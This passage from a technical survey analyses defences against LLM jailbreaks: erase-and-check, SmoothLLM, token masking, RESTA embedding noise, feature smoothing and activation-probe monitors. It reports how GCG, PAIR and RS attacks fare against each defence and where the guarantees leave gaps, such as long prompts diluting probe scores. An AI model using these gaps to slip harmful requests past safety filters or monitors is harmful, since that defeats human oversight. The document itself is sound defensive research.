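If errors were independent, an error rate of 0.3% per version would produce a false alarm rate of about 6% at d = 20, which is roughly what Kumar and colleagues measured. In practice the errors are related, because neighbouring versions differ by a single token. Short fragments caused particular trouble because Llama 2 often responded to them by asking for clarification, and the procedure flags any response without a phrase such as "not harmful".

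Accuracy on safe prompts stayed above 94% up to d = 30, but those prompts averaged about 15 tokens and none was longer than 33. Raising d beyond a prompt's length adds no versions to check, because there are no more tokens to erase. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about accuracy when a user pastes in a whole document.

### Attacks in the middle of the prompt

The same proof works if the attacker can insert one block of up to d tokens anywhere, provided the procedure erases every possible block of up to d tokens. It also works for d extra tokens scattered through the prompt, if the procedure tries every combination. In each case one of the shortened versions equals the original request. The number of versions grows very quickly, as a prompt of 100 tokens shows:

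| Where the added tokens may be | Filter calls for d = 3 | Filter calls for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | More than 10^20 |

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues erased at most 12 tokens in a block or 3 scattered tokens. Erasing up to 30 tokens from the end of a prompt took about 1.5 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 processor.

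False alarms also increase with the number of calls. If each version independently had a 0.3% chance of being wrongly flagged, checking 1,811 versions would produce a false alarm on almost every safe prompt. Accuracy on safe prompts did fall faster when the researchers erased blocks than when they erased only from the end.

They largely fixed this by replacing Llama 2 with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and training it on harmful prompts, safe prompts and shortened versions of the safe prompts. They didn't add shortened versions of the harmful prompts, because a piece of a harmful request may be harmless. The new filter flagged all of the harmful test prompts. With blocks of up to 30 tokens, it labelled more than 99% of safe prompts correctly and took under half a second for each. The reported figure for suffixes is 98%.

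But the test was fairly easy. It had only 120 harmful prompts, so a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate of about 97%. All the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and all the safe ones from ChatGPT, so a classifier could separate them partly by style. Any mistakes the filter makes on plain requests carry over to the certificate, so its practical value depends on how well the filter handles requests unlike those in AdvBench.

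### Why one flag is enough

Erase-and-check resembles smoothing with a very low threshold, since one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a majority vote over the same versions and proved that it can't certify suffixes longer than d/2. A suffix of l tokens leaves some of the attack in the first l versions, and a successful attacker can make the filter label all of those safe, so flags from the remaining versions must make up a majority of all d + 1.

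Another weakness of the majority vote is that, once the suffix is gone, further erasing removes words from the request itself. "How do I make a bomb" soon becomes "How do I make a", which looks harmless. A majority vote catches the prompt only if the filter flags many of these shortened versions. Erase-and-check rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version, so flagging the complete request without the suffix is enough. However, a single mistaken flag is also enough to reject a harmless prompt.

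A faster version of the procedure, RandEC, checks the full prompt and a random sample of the shortened ones. When prompts carried 20-token GCG suffixes optimised to fool the DistilBERT filter, the filter alone caught none of them, but checking a fifth of the shortened versions caught more than 90%. A sample of that size would include the version with exactly the suffix erased only about a fifth of the time, so most of the detections must have come from versions in which part of the suffix remained or part of the request was missing. This is further evidence that GCG suffixes are fragile, in this case to erased tokens rather than changed characters. RandEC has no certificate, because an attacker may find a suffix that works until its last token is erased.

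### Removing random tokens around a fixed template

Erasing from the end doesn't help if the attacker changes words inside the request. Random masking covers that case, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* adapts it to chat models. A chat prompt consists of the user's text and a fixed frame around it, which includes the operator's instructions and the markers that separate speakers. The user can't alter the frame, and a model may stop working properly if parts of it disappear, so the method keeps the whole frame and a random selection of the user's tokens.

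To remove a token, the program blocks the model's attention to it, so that no other token can draw information from it. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, whereas deleting the token would shift everything after it. Replacing the token with a mask symbol would add a symbol that most chat models were not trained on. Since the frame is the same in every copy, the model can also process it once and reuse the result.

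Chat models do poorly on text with large gaps, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to give the right safety label when random portions of a prompt were missing. They call this noise-augmented alignment tuning. It resembles training an image classifier on noisy photographs, and it doesn't use examples of particular attacks.

Keeping 70% of the user's tokens reduced the reported success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2% and accuracy on ordinary questions from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 3.5% but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 74.3%. Keeping only 30% of the tokens reduced GCG's success rate to 0.1% and accuracy on ordinary questions to 68.2%.

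### A certificate that doesn't follow from its proof

The paper also reports large certified radii, which don't follow from its proof. Suppose the user's text has n tokens, the program keeps s of them, and an attacker has replaced r. The share of copies that contain none of the replaced tokens is

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s)

As with independent masking, a vote share p for the correct label can fall to p − (1 − ρ), which has to stay above one half. Put in terms of the margin between the two labels, the condition is

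margin > 2(1 − ρ)

The paper's proof gives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm use margin > 1 − 2ρ, a threshold that is lower by 1. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the condition for plain masking with the factor of 2, as the proof does.

When the program keeps 70% of the tokens, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies. The condition then requires a margin above 1.4, so it can't be met, because a margin can't exceed 1. A classifier described in the paper shows why. It gives the wrong label whenever it sees a certain trigger word and otherwise behaves normally. If an attacker puts that word into the prompt once, 70% of the copies get the wrong label and the majority flips, even if the vote was unanimous before.

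| User tokens kept | Largest radius the proof allows | Average radius reported for GCG |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 14.6 tokens |
| 50% | None | 18.4 tokens |
| 30% | 1 token | 22.5 tokens |

The faulty condition doesn't fully explain the reported radii either. It would allow a radius of at most 7 with 70% of the tokens kept and a unanimous vote over 100,000 copies.

The attack success rates don't depend on the proof, so they could still be right. But the paper's reported measurements are also inconsistent. It says it measures ordinary performance with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but gives 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting. Until someone repeats the experiments, they are weak evidence that removing tokens works better than changing characters.

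To have a sound certificate, the method would have to either keep far fewer tokens, which would often remove the words that make a request harmful, or use a threshold much lower than one half, which would cause more false alarms.

### Where each method expects the attack to be

The methods differ most in their assumptions about how an attacker can change the text. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the audit of prompt defences, bases its tests on these assumptions.

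| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the attack | May the attacker change the request itself? |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A suffix that always fails after k changed characters | No |
| SmoothLLM with ε | A suffix that usually fails after k changed characters | No |
| Erase-and-check, suffix version | At most d tokens added at the end | No |
| Erase-and-check, block version | At most d tokens added in one block | No |
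| Erase-and-check, scattered version | At most d tokens added anywhere | No |
| Random masking or replacement of tokens | A limited number of replaced tokens anywhere in the user's text | Yes, within the limit |

SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt, so it can be applied without knowing where the suffix begins, but a short suffix after a long request receives few of the changes. If the suffix in the Llama 2 example had 20 characters instead of 95, with the same total length and 10% noise, on average fewer than two of the sixteen changes would land in it, and an 8-unstable suffix would almost always survive. A short suffix may also be easier to break, in which case k would be smaller.

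Erase-and-check protects against added tokens, while random masking protects mainly against replaced ones. If an attacker appends twenty tokens of gibberish to a request, erase-and-check needs 21 filter calls, one of which checks the original request. A masking certificate covers such a suffix only if it fits within padding reserved for it and is no longer than the certified radius. In Chen and colleagues' padded test, randomly replacing tokens instead of masking them gave the Llama-3-8B detector an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. If the attacker instead replaces one word of the request with a code word, erasing tokens can't restore the original, so even the version of erase-and-check that erases scattered tokens gives no guarantee. Masking or random replacement can cover that change.

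An attacker can both replace a word in the request and add a suffix. None of these certificates covers that combination, but a system could in principle use erasing and smoothing together. It would erase up to d tokens from the end and run a smoothed filter on each remaining version. One version would be the request with the replaced word but no suffix, which the smoothed filter would flag if its certificate allowed one replacement. With d = 20 and 100,000 noisy copies of each version, screening one prompt would take about two million filter calls, and a false alarm on any of the 21 versions would block a harmless user.

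## Noise in the token embeddings

Noise on the text is coarse, because masking a token removes it from that copy and changing a character can break a familiar word into pieces that are rare in the model's training data. With noise on the token embeddings, the operator can make the noise as weak as they like by lowering σ, so every copy can keep a slightly altered version of every word. A second argument for embedding noise is that nearby vectors carry related meanings, so it should preserve more of a prompt's meaning than random typos do.

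### Whether nearby vectors have related meanings

In GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 coordinates per embedding vector, most tokens are about equally far from any given token. *Mapping the semantic void*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, measured the Euclidean distance between 10 million random pairs of tokens and found an average of 1.419, a minimum of 0.043 and a maximum of 1.752. Nearly all tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from their common mean. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are 1.414 apart, so a typical pair of tokens, seen from the mean, is almost exactly perpendicular. These measurements only weakly support Quanta Magazine's comparison of embeddings to coordinates on a map, where "dog" has more similar coordinates to "cat" than to "chair", although related words may well be closer than the average pair.

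Random noise hardly ever turns a token into one of its neighbours. To do so, it would have to move the vector past the midpoint between the two tokens, and only the part of the noise along the line between them helps. That part has standard deviation σ, so with σ = 0.04 the midpoint of an average pair is nearly 18 standard deviations away. The whole noise vector is much longer, about σ·√4096 = 2.6, but it is spread over 4,096 coordinates and almost none of it points toward any particular token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for shifts chosen using the model's gradients. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the nearest token in the vocabulary stayed the same for every vector in all six tasks.

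If noise doesn't lead to related words, it matters how a model interprets the points between tokens. *Mapping the semantic void III* took ten words that GPT-J defines well, including "trumpet", "thief" and "DNA", added random vectors of seven different lengths to each, and prompted the model to define the result. The definitions decayed gradually, and traces of some survived noise of length 4.6. When the study rescaled each noisy vector to the token's original distance from the mean, the definitions decayed much faster, and almost nothing of them remained beyond a distance of 1. The study also sampled 1,000 random points about as far from the mean as real tokens are, and about 94% of their definitions fell into four generic themes, such as "a person who is a member of a group". Noise therefore seems to make a word vaguer, and seldom moves it toward a synonym. The experiment added noise to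 only one word in each prompt, so a model probably tolerates less noise when it is added to every word.

The same σ may also blur some words more than others. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) argues that tokens lie on a stratified manifold, made of pieces of different dimension joined together, rather than on one smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens, including "Georgia", "Defence" and "reckless", at which a statistical test rejects the assumption of a smooth neighbourhood. If the word that makes a request harmful is one of these irregular tokens, results for ordinary words may be a poor guide to how much noise it can tolerate.

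The argument from fine control over the noise holds up better than the argument from related meanings.

### RESTA: noise on the prompt, votes on the answer

Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, introduced a defence called RESTA, short for Randomized Embedding Smoothing and Token Aggregation. It protects a model that writes answers, not a classifier. In their experiments it worked as follows:

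1. The program looks up the embeddings of the prompt and makes ten copies. In each copy it adds fresh noise to every token of the user's text. The operator's instructions and the chat template stay clean.
2. The model proposes the most probable next token for each copy. The token with the most votes becomes the next token of the answer, and the program appends it, without noise, to all ten copies.
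3. After 20 tokens the program drops the noisy copies. The model writes the rest of the answer from the original prompt and the 20 tokens chosen so far.

Unlike SmoothLLM, RESTA needs no judge, because the copies vote on individual tokens rather than whole answers. It also takes less compute. For a 150-token answer, the model generates 10 × 20 + 130 = 330 tokens, compared with 1,500 for ten full answers.

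Using smoothing only for the first 20 tokens of an answer relies on chat models usually continuing to refuse after opening with "Sorry, but I cannot". From the 21st token on, the model processes the attack in full again, so an attack that made it refuse at first and then comply would get past the defence. The experiments stopped each answer at 150 tokens and could not have detected a later reversal.

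### Four kinds of noise

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of adding noise to an embedding e. The table gives the range of σ over which GCG's success rate against the chat model Vicuna-13B fell from near its undefended level of 94% to near zero. The last column converts σ into the typical length of the noise vector, given that Vicuna-13B's embeddings have 5,120 coordinates.

| Noise | What the program adds to e | Range of σ | Typical length |
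|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | A Gaussian number in every coordinate | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Orthogonal | The same, without the part that points along e | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Hard directional | A single Gaussian number times the direction of e | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Soft directional | A Gaussian number in every coordinate, times that coordinate of e's direction | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |

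The values of σ differ by a factor of up to 60, mostly because the four kinds of noise are added to different numbers of coordinates. They took effect at broadly similar strengths when measured by the length of the noise vector.

The directional variants are meant to preserve the vector's direction, which may hold much of its meaning. *LLM Basics*, an explanatory post on LessWrong, also recommends thinking of token vectors as directions with a size, because distances between points can mislead. Hard noise changes only the size. Models of the Llama family, to which Vicuna belongs, rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so hard noise normally has no effect there. It has an effect later, when the model adds the layer's output to the vector as it was before rescaling.

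Hard noise can also reverse a vector if the random number is negative and its magnitude is larger than the vector's length. With σ = 1.0, this would happen to about 2% of vectors of length 2, a typical length for GPT-J, and to 16% of vectors of length 1.

Soft noise preserves the direction of a token embedding e less well than its name suggests. It draws a separate random number for each coordinate, so positive and negative contributions along e mostly cancel. If the length of e is spread over thousands of coordinates, nearly all of the noise is at right angles to e.

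### What RESTA achieved

The attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The set for Vicuna-13B had 100 GCG prompts, 82 PAIR prompts and 100 prompts from RS, an attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search. Llama-3-70B judged whether each answer was unsafe. The researchers measured ordinary usefulness with AlpacaEval and IFEval. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, GPT-4o picks the better of two answers, the model's and a stored one from Vicuna-13B. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word count.

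One comparison method keeps RESTA's voting but changes characters instead of adding noise to the embeddings. Comparing it with RESTA shows how much of the result is due to the embedding noise.

| Attack | Defence | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 94% | 61.5% | 47% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 7% | 27.8% | 24% |
| GCG | Changed characters, RESTA's voting | 44% | 47.5% | 31.4% |
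| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.8 | 9% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| GCG | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 2% | 50.3% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | None | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| PAIR | Changed characters, RESTA's voting | 63.4% | 46.1% | 32.3% |
| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 0.4 | 50% | 60.5% | 44.4% |
| PAIR | RESTA, hard noise, σ = 1.0 | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

Embedding noise clearly defended against GCG better than character changes did. With both defences at an IFEval score of 31.4%, the attack succeeded 9% of the time against embedding noise and 44% against character changes. But that IFEval score is a third lower than the undefended model's. The AlpacaEval score hardly drops, but a user who asks for exactly 200 words or a particular format would notice the difference.

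PAIR was harder to stop, as it was for SmoothLLM. It still succeeded in three cases out of ten at a noise level that lowered the model's IFEval score by about 40%. Soft noise at σ = 1.5 reduced the success rate of RS from 96% to 44%. On Llama-2-7B, the RS success rate fell from 69% to zero, but changing 2% of the characters also reduced it to zero with a similar loss of performance, so embedding noise had no clear advantage.

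These figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness. The table reports different settings for different attacks, and the researchers chose them from results on the same prompts. An operator has to choose one setting before knowing what attack will come. The prompts were also fixed in advance and written against undefended models. GCG is easy to catch by other means. Hase and colleagues found that a filter for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model, caught every GCG prompt while rejecting fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The filter was of little use against the other attacks.

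### If the protected model were a classifier

RESTA would be simpler for a guard model that answers with a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", because it would need only one round of voting. RESTA with a one-token answer is an ordinary smoothed classifier, and an attack would have no later tokens to influence. With isotropic noise, the vote would also have a certified radius in embedding space.

A classifier would be harder to defend this way, though. Noise protects a chat model if the answer is harmless, whether the model refused the request or wrote something irrelevant because the noise had obscured the request's meaning. The judge saw only the answer, so both count as a successful defence. If noise obscures the meaning of a request to a classifier, the classifier will probably label it safe, and the attack will succeed. The low attack success rates at high noise therefore don't show how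 often a smoothed classifier would still detect the harm, especially as some embedding-based safety classifiers fail badly under small shifts.

Hase and colleagues argue that guard models must themselves be robust, and cite a query-based attack that worked against OpenAI's moderation system. But they tested the guard model Llama-Guard-3 only without noise. Given the prompts and answers from JailbreakBench, it flagged 313 of 328 successful jailbreaks, and 14 of the 15 it missed came from PAIR. It also flagged 36 of 54 failed attacks, which the researchers count as false positives, although these prompts also had a harmful purpose. There was little for smoothing to improve because the attacks targeted chat models, not the guard. A useful test would need attacks optimised against the guard model and a large set of harmless prompts to measure false positives.

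No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested embedding noise as a defence for a guard model or toxicity classifier. Related work either protects a generating model, as RESTA does, or trains an adapter after the embedding layer to repair the vectors.

Training the classifier on noisy embeddings would be an obvious first step, as it was for images. In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that adding noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score from 29.8% to 64.7%, while scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same. The noise was weaker than RESTA's, with a standard deviation of about 0.0045 per coordinate for a 100-token text at one setting, and they switched it off for testing. They also warn that further fine-tuning of a chat model may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output.

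Such training could also undo the protection against typed attacks. At RESTA's noise levels, the entry in the embedding table nearest to a noisy embedding is almost always the original token's, assuming that Vicuna's tokens are spaced roughly like GPT-J's. A classifier that learned to recover the original tokens would treat every noisy copy as if it were clean. The smoothed classifier would then give the same verdict as the unsmoothed one on any typed prompt, including a successful attack, even though its nearly unanimous votes would look like robustness.

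### A token swap is longer than the radius

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* argues that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for token inputs because a vocabulary is a list, not a continuous space. Gaussian noise can be added to the tokens' embedding vectors, and the resulting certificate is valid for changes to those vectors. But it protects against a replaced token only if the certified radius exceeds the distance between the old and new tokens' vectors.

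For a majority vote, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The next table gives the radii for the lowest and highest isotropic noise levels in RESTA's range and compares them with GPT-J's average token distance of 1.419.

| Vote for "unsafe" | Radius at σ = 0.01 | Radius at σ = 0.04 | σ needed to cover an average swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (exact share) | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 copies | 0.027 | 0.107 | 0.53 |
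| 100,000 of 100,000 copies | 0.040 | 0.158 | 0.36 |

At σ = 0.01, a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies guarantees a radius smaller than 0.043, the distance between the closest pair of tokens in the sample. At σ = 0.04, the radius exceeds that distance but is only a ninth of the distance of an average token swap. Swapping the closest pair may also be of little use to an attacker, because GPT-J has about a thousand tokens whose embeddings are unusually near the mean, and many of these barely moved from their random starting positions during training.

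The noise levels come from Vicuna and the distances from GPT-J, and the two models' embeddings may be on different scales. This doesn't matter much, because Vicuna's tokens would have to be nine times closer together than GPT-J's for the best radius in the table to cover an average token swap. Lowering the decision threshold to 4.6×10⁻⁵ adds about 3.9σ to each radius, but at σ = 0.04 the largest radius is still only about 0.31.

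Adding enough noise to close the gap would destroy the text. At σ = 0.36, the noise vector has a length of about 23, compared with about 2 for a GPT-J embedding. A certificate would require the classifier to label nearly every noisy copy "unsafe".

Such a certificate would also be undesirable. Most tokens are about equally far from any given token, so a radius that covers an average swap covers roughly half the vocabulary. A filter with this certificate for "How do I make a bomb" would also have to flag the question with "bomb" replaced by any of thousands of other tokens, and many of those questions would be harmless.

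Other ways of certifying language models face the same mismatch. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that certain attention patterns stay stable under small embedding changes, by calculating bounds rather than adding random noise. They also measured the distance from each of the 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance was 0.106 and the minimum was 0.030. Their proofs covered changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which is at most 7% of the minimum distance and about 1–2% of the median.

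Zhang and colleagues say their guarantee is meant for continuous attacks, not attacks that replace words. *MixAT* (2025), which combines both kinds of attack in training, notes that the vectors from continuous attacks generally match no real token.

### Combining masked tokens with embedding noise

A certificate based on the number of changed tokens treats replacing "large" with "big" the same as replacing "cake" with "bomb". It must hold for the worst possible replacement, even if the attacker makes a mild one.

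*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML 2026, tries to make the perturbation budget more fine-grained. The method, DCRS, keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. Its certificate accounts for both how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved. It applies to generative models. Padding with dummy tokens again makes room for a suffix, and the certificate covers any suffix of a fixed length.

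A simple bound, cruder than a purpose-built certificate might be, shows how the two kinds of noise work together. Suppose the program hides each token with probability β, an attacker replaces r tokens, and the replacements move the embeddings by a total Euclidean distance D. As with masking alone, the attack has no effect in a share β^r of the copies. In the others, the attack shifts a Gaussian cloud by at most D, which can change the probability of any verdict by at most 2Φ(D/2σ) − 1. So

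worst-case unsafe share ≥ p − (1 − β^r) · (2Φ(D/2σ) − 1)

The last factor is practically 1 when D is large compared with σ, so the formula reduces to the one for masking alone. When D is small, the factor is close to zero, and changing even many tokens does little damage.

With p = 0.95 and half of the tokens hidden, masking alone can't certify a majority vote against a single token replacement. Masking combined with embedding noise can, if the replacement moves the vector by less than about 3.3σ. At σ = 0.04 this limit is 0.13, less than a tenth of GPT-J's average token distance. A suffix of twenty tokens, each at an average distance from the dummy it replaces, moves the vectors by a total of about 6.3, and at that distance the embedding noise adds nothing to the guarantee from masking.

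The finer budget therefore helps only if many useful replacements are unusually close to the original token, or if the model can still process the prompt correctly under far more noise than RESTA used. The first condition looks doubtful in GPT-J, where the distances are so similar that counting the changed tokens nearly measures how far they moved. A nearby replacement can also change the meaning in ways that matter. "Milligrams" and "grams" could be near neighbours, yet the difference may decide whether a question about a dose is dangerous.

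An inserted word shifts the words after it, which disrupts a limit on embedding distance just as it disrupts a limit on the number of changed tokens. *Text-CRS* (2023), an earlier framework for ordinary text classifiers, handles this by splitting each edit into a reordering of positions and a change of embeddings, with a guarantee for each part. It covers synonym replacement, word reordering, insertion and deletion. For a safety filter, this would match what a user can type better than a limit on embedding changes alone, but the guarantee for new words would still depend on how far apart their vectors are.

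## Smoothing hidden activations and the scores of a monitor

A classifier that reads hidden activations can average activations or scores after the embedding layer. One method averages the activations over noisy copies of the input. It comes with a proof, but the main experiments used images. Another method averages a probe's scores over the tokens of one unaltered text. The monitors that Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe rely on this method, although it has no proof.

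Adding noise directly to a hidden activation would give a certificate of little use against typed attacks, because nobody knows how far a rewritten prompt moves the activation. A guarantee about changes to the input requires adding the noise to the input.

### Averaging features over noisy images

Xia and colleagues average the feature vectors of noisy copies of an image, after scaling each vector to length 1. Their bound applies to the features themselves, so it holds however a later stage uses them. Addepalli and colleagues had already added randomness to the features of image classifiers in 2021, in a method called feature-level stochastic smoothing.

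The bound depends on how well the encoder copes with noise when nobody is attacking. Let f(x) be the feature of the clean image, and let

S = ½ · (1 + average cosine between f(x + noise) and f(x))

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean one, S is 0.95. For an attack of length ε, the cosine between the averaged feature of the attacked image and the clean feature is at least

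2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided this number is positive. The expression inside is the Gaussian certificate with S in place of the vote p. The same proof works because S, like p, is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. Doubling and subtracting 1 turns the result back into a cosine.

With S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum cosine similarity is 0.75 for an attack of length 0.25 and 0.48 for one of length 0.5. Beyond length 0.82, there is no guarantee. Without an attack, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.9, because the bound compares a smoothed feature with an unsmoothed one.

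Ordinary encoders tolerate noise poorly. Xia and colleagues tested three that link images to text, and defined the certified radius as the size of the largest attack for which the guaranteed cosine stays at 0.5 or above. With σ = 0.5, the radius averaged 0.10 for CLIP, 0.13 for SigLIP 2 and 0.01 for EVA-CLIP. The averages rose to 0.46, 0.51 and 0.36 when the researchers left the encoders unchanged but added a denoiser before each one and a small network after it to correct the features. Estimating S required 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

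To succeed, real attacks had to be several times longer than the certified lengths. The certificates covered only 2% of images at length 0.75. An attacker with full access to the SigLIP 2 encoder and both added networks pushed the cosine to 0.5 or below for 3% of images at length 2 and for 54% at length 4.

Xia and colleagues also put a smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model that answers questions about images. Three attacks were meant to make the model describe a different picture. They succeeded on 88% to 94% of 100 images against the unprotected model, but on 3% to 6% when the encoder averaged over eight noisy copies. Accuracy on unattacked images stayed at 92%. The certificates don't cover these attacks, because each attack could change every pixel value by 16 brightness levels out of 255. In a 224 × 224 colour image, those changes can add up to a length of about 24,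 dozens of times the certified radius. The evidence is therefore empirical and limited to three attacks, none of which was designed to get harmful content past a safety filter.

### When a stable feature gives a stable verdict

A feature that hardly moves can still cross a decision boundary if it starts close enough. In Xia and colleagues' experiments with SigLIP 2 and σ = 0.5, the smoothed system labelled 91% of images from 50 ImageNet classes correctly, and 86% were certified correct at radius 0.25. With the same encoder and noise, it chose a correct caption for 44% of photographs, and only 10.5% were certified at that radius. Many of the captions have similar meanings, so a small shift in the feature's direction changes which one fits best. A safety classifier has the same difficulty when a harmful request and a harmless one differ by a single word.

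Labels can also stay correct when an attack changes the features substantially. At an attack length of 16, fewer than 1% of CLIP's features kept a cosine above 0.5 with the clean feature, yet 86% of the ImageNet labels were still correct. The 86% overstates how robust the labels are, because the attack was designed to turn each feature away from its clean direction, not to change the label. An attacker who targeted the decision boundary would probably change more labels.

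For a linear probe, a short calculation shows how stable the feature has to be. Xia and colleagues don't treat probes, so the condition is derived here, using the same geometry as their certificate for captions.

Take a probe without a constant term, which labels a feature unsafe when w·z is above zero. That is the case exactly when the angle between the feature z and the probe direction w is less than 90 degrees. Let the clean feature lie at an angle θ from w, and let γ be the guaranteed cosine. The attack can turn the feature by at most arccos(γ), and in the worst case it turns it straight away from w. The verdict is therefore safe from change if

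θ + arccos(γ) < 90°

A guaranteed cosine of 0.5 allows a turn of 60 degrees, so it protects only features within 30 degrees of the probe direction. For the example with S = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, the condition gives:

| Length of attack | Guaranteed cosine | Largest possible turn | Verdict protected if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 26° | 64° |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 42° | 48° |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 61° | 29° |
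| 0.75 | 0.12 | 83° | 7° |

Requiring the feature to lie within 30 degrees of w is very strict in a space of thousands of dimensions, because at least three quarters of its squared length must then lie along w. An activation also represents the topic, language and grammar of a text, and most of those differences lie in other directions. If the cosine between the feature and w is 0.2, θ is about 78 degrees and γ has to exceed 0.98. The average radius for SigLIP 2 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.91 under noise, so an encoder with that average couldn't guarantee the verdict even against an attack of length zero.

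The operator can get a stronger guarantee by certifying the probe's output directly. The feature bound protects against movement in every direction, but only movement along w affects a linear probe. For unit-length features, the cosine with w lies between −1 and 1, so the Gaussian certificate applies to it as well. If the noisy features have an average cosine c with w, the sign of the averaged score cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹((1 + c)/2). For c = 0.2 this radius is 0.25σ, whereas the feature bound gave no guarantee. If 95% of the noisy copies score above zero, a majority vote over their verdicts gives a certified radius of 1.64σ.

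In this procedure, the noise passes through a nonlinear encoder before it reaches the probe, and averaging can change the label. By contrast, adding noise directly to a linear probe's input leaves its labels unchanged under a majority vote.

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) gives another reason to care more about the distance from the boundary than about the whole feature. Sim and Park took the activation of a prompt's last token at every layer of nine chat models and measured how far it lay on the safe or unsafe side. That position, and the number of layers over which it persisted, accounted for most of their probe's ability to separate safe from unsafe prompts. Movement from one layer to the next added little.

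The probe ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one 95.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the best single layer. At a false alarm rate of 3%, it detected about 8 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts. All the methods did worse on three harder test sets, where the probe's ranking accuracy fell to about 88%. These tests added no noise, but they suggest that harder prompts often lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, where a guarantee about the feature is least useful.

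### Averaging a probe's scores along a text

A probe on a language model gives every token a score, and the monitor has to turn those scores into one decision. This is where most of the averaging in practice takes place. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sets out the usual choices, including the mean over the whole text, the highest single score, and the highest mean in a moving window. For scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the window rule with T tokens computes

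highest value of (s_i + … + s_{i+T−1}) / T over all starting points i

An exponential moving average is a cheaper alternative. It keeps one running value m and updates it at each token j:

m_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·m_{j−1}

The monitor then uses the highest value that m reaches. Kramár and colleagues credit this rule to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study of probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and set α to 0.5, as that study does.

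The table compares the rules on an example text in which 2,000 harmless tokens score 0 and 20 consecutive harmful tokens score 5. It also shows what happens if a single harmless token scores 5 by mistake, and if the 20 harmful tokens are spread evenly through the text.

| Rule | 20 harmful tokens in a row | One stray token | 20 harmful tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole text | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
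| Highest mean of 16 tokens | 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Highest single token | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The harmful passage barely changes the mean of the token scores, and an attacker can reduce its effect further by adding harmless text. Adding text doesn't lower the highest token score, but using that score means a single harmless token mistakenly scored high causes a false alarm. Averaging over a 16-token window gives the harmful passage a score 16 times that of the mistaken token. This fails when the harmful tokens are spread so thinly that each window contains only one, because the window then scores no higher than one containing a single mistake.

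A window can also be too long. With a window of 100 tokens, the harmful passage in the example would score 1 instead of 5. The best window is roughly as long as the shortest passage in which the probe can recognise harm, and that length varies with the kind of content.

Kramár and colleagues measured dilution on a large scale. They placed requests for help with cyberattacks in long prompts filled with computer code and compared the results with those on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained the probes in this table only on shorter texts:

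| Probe and rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, highest token for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Tests on short prompts would hardly have revealed the problem, since the linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks on those prompts with the mean and 11.4% with the moving average.

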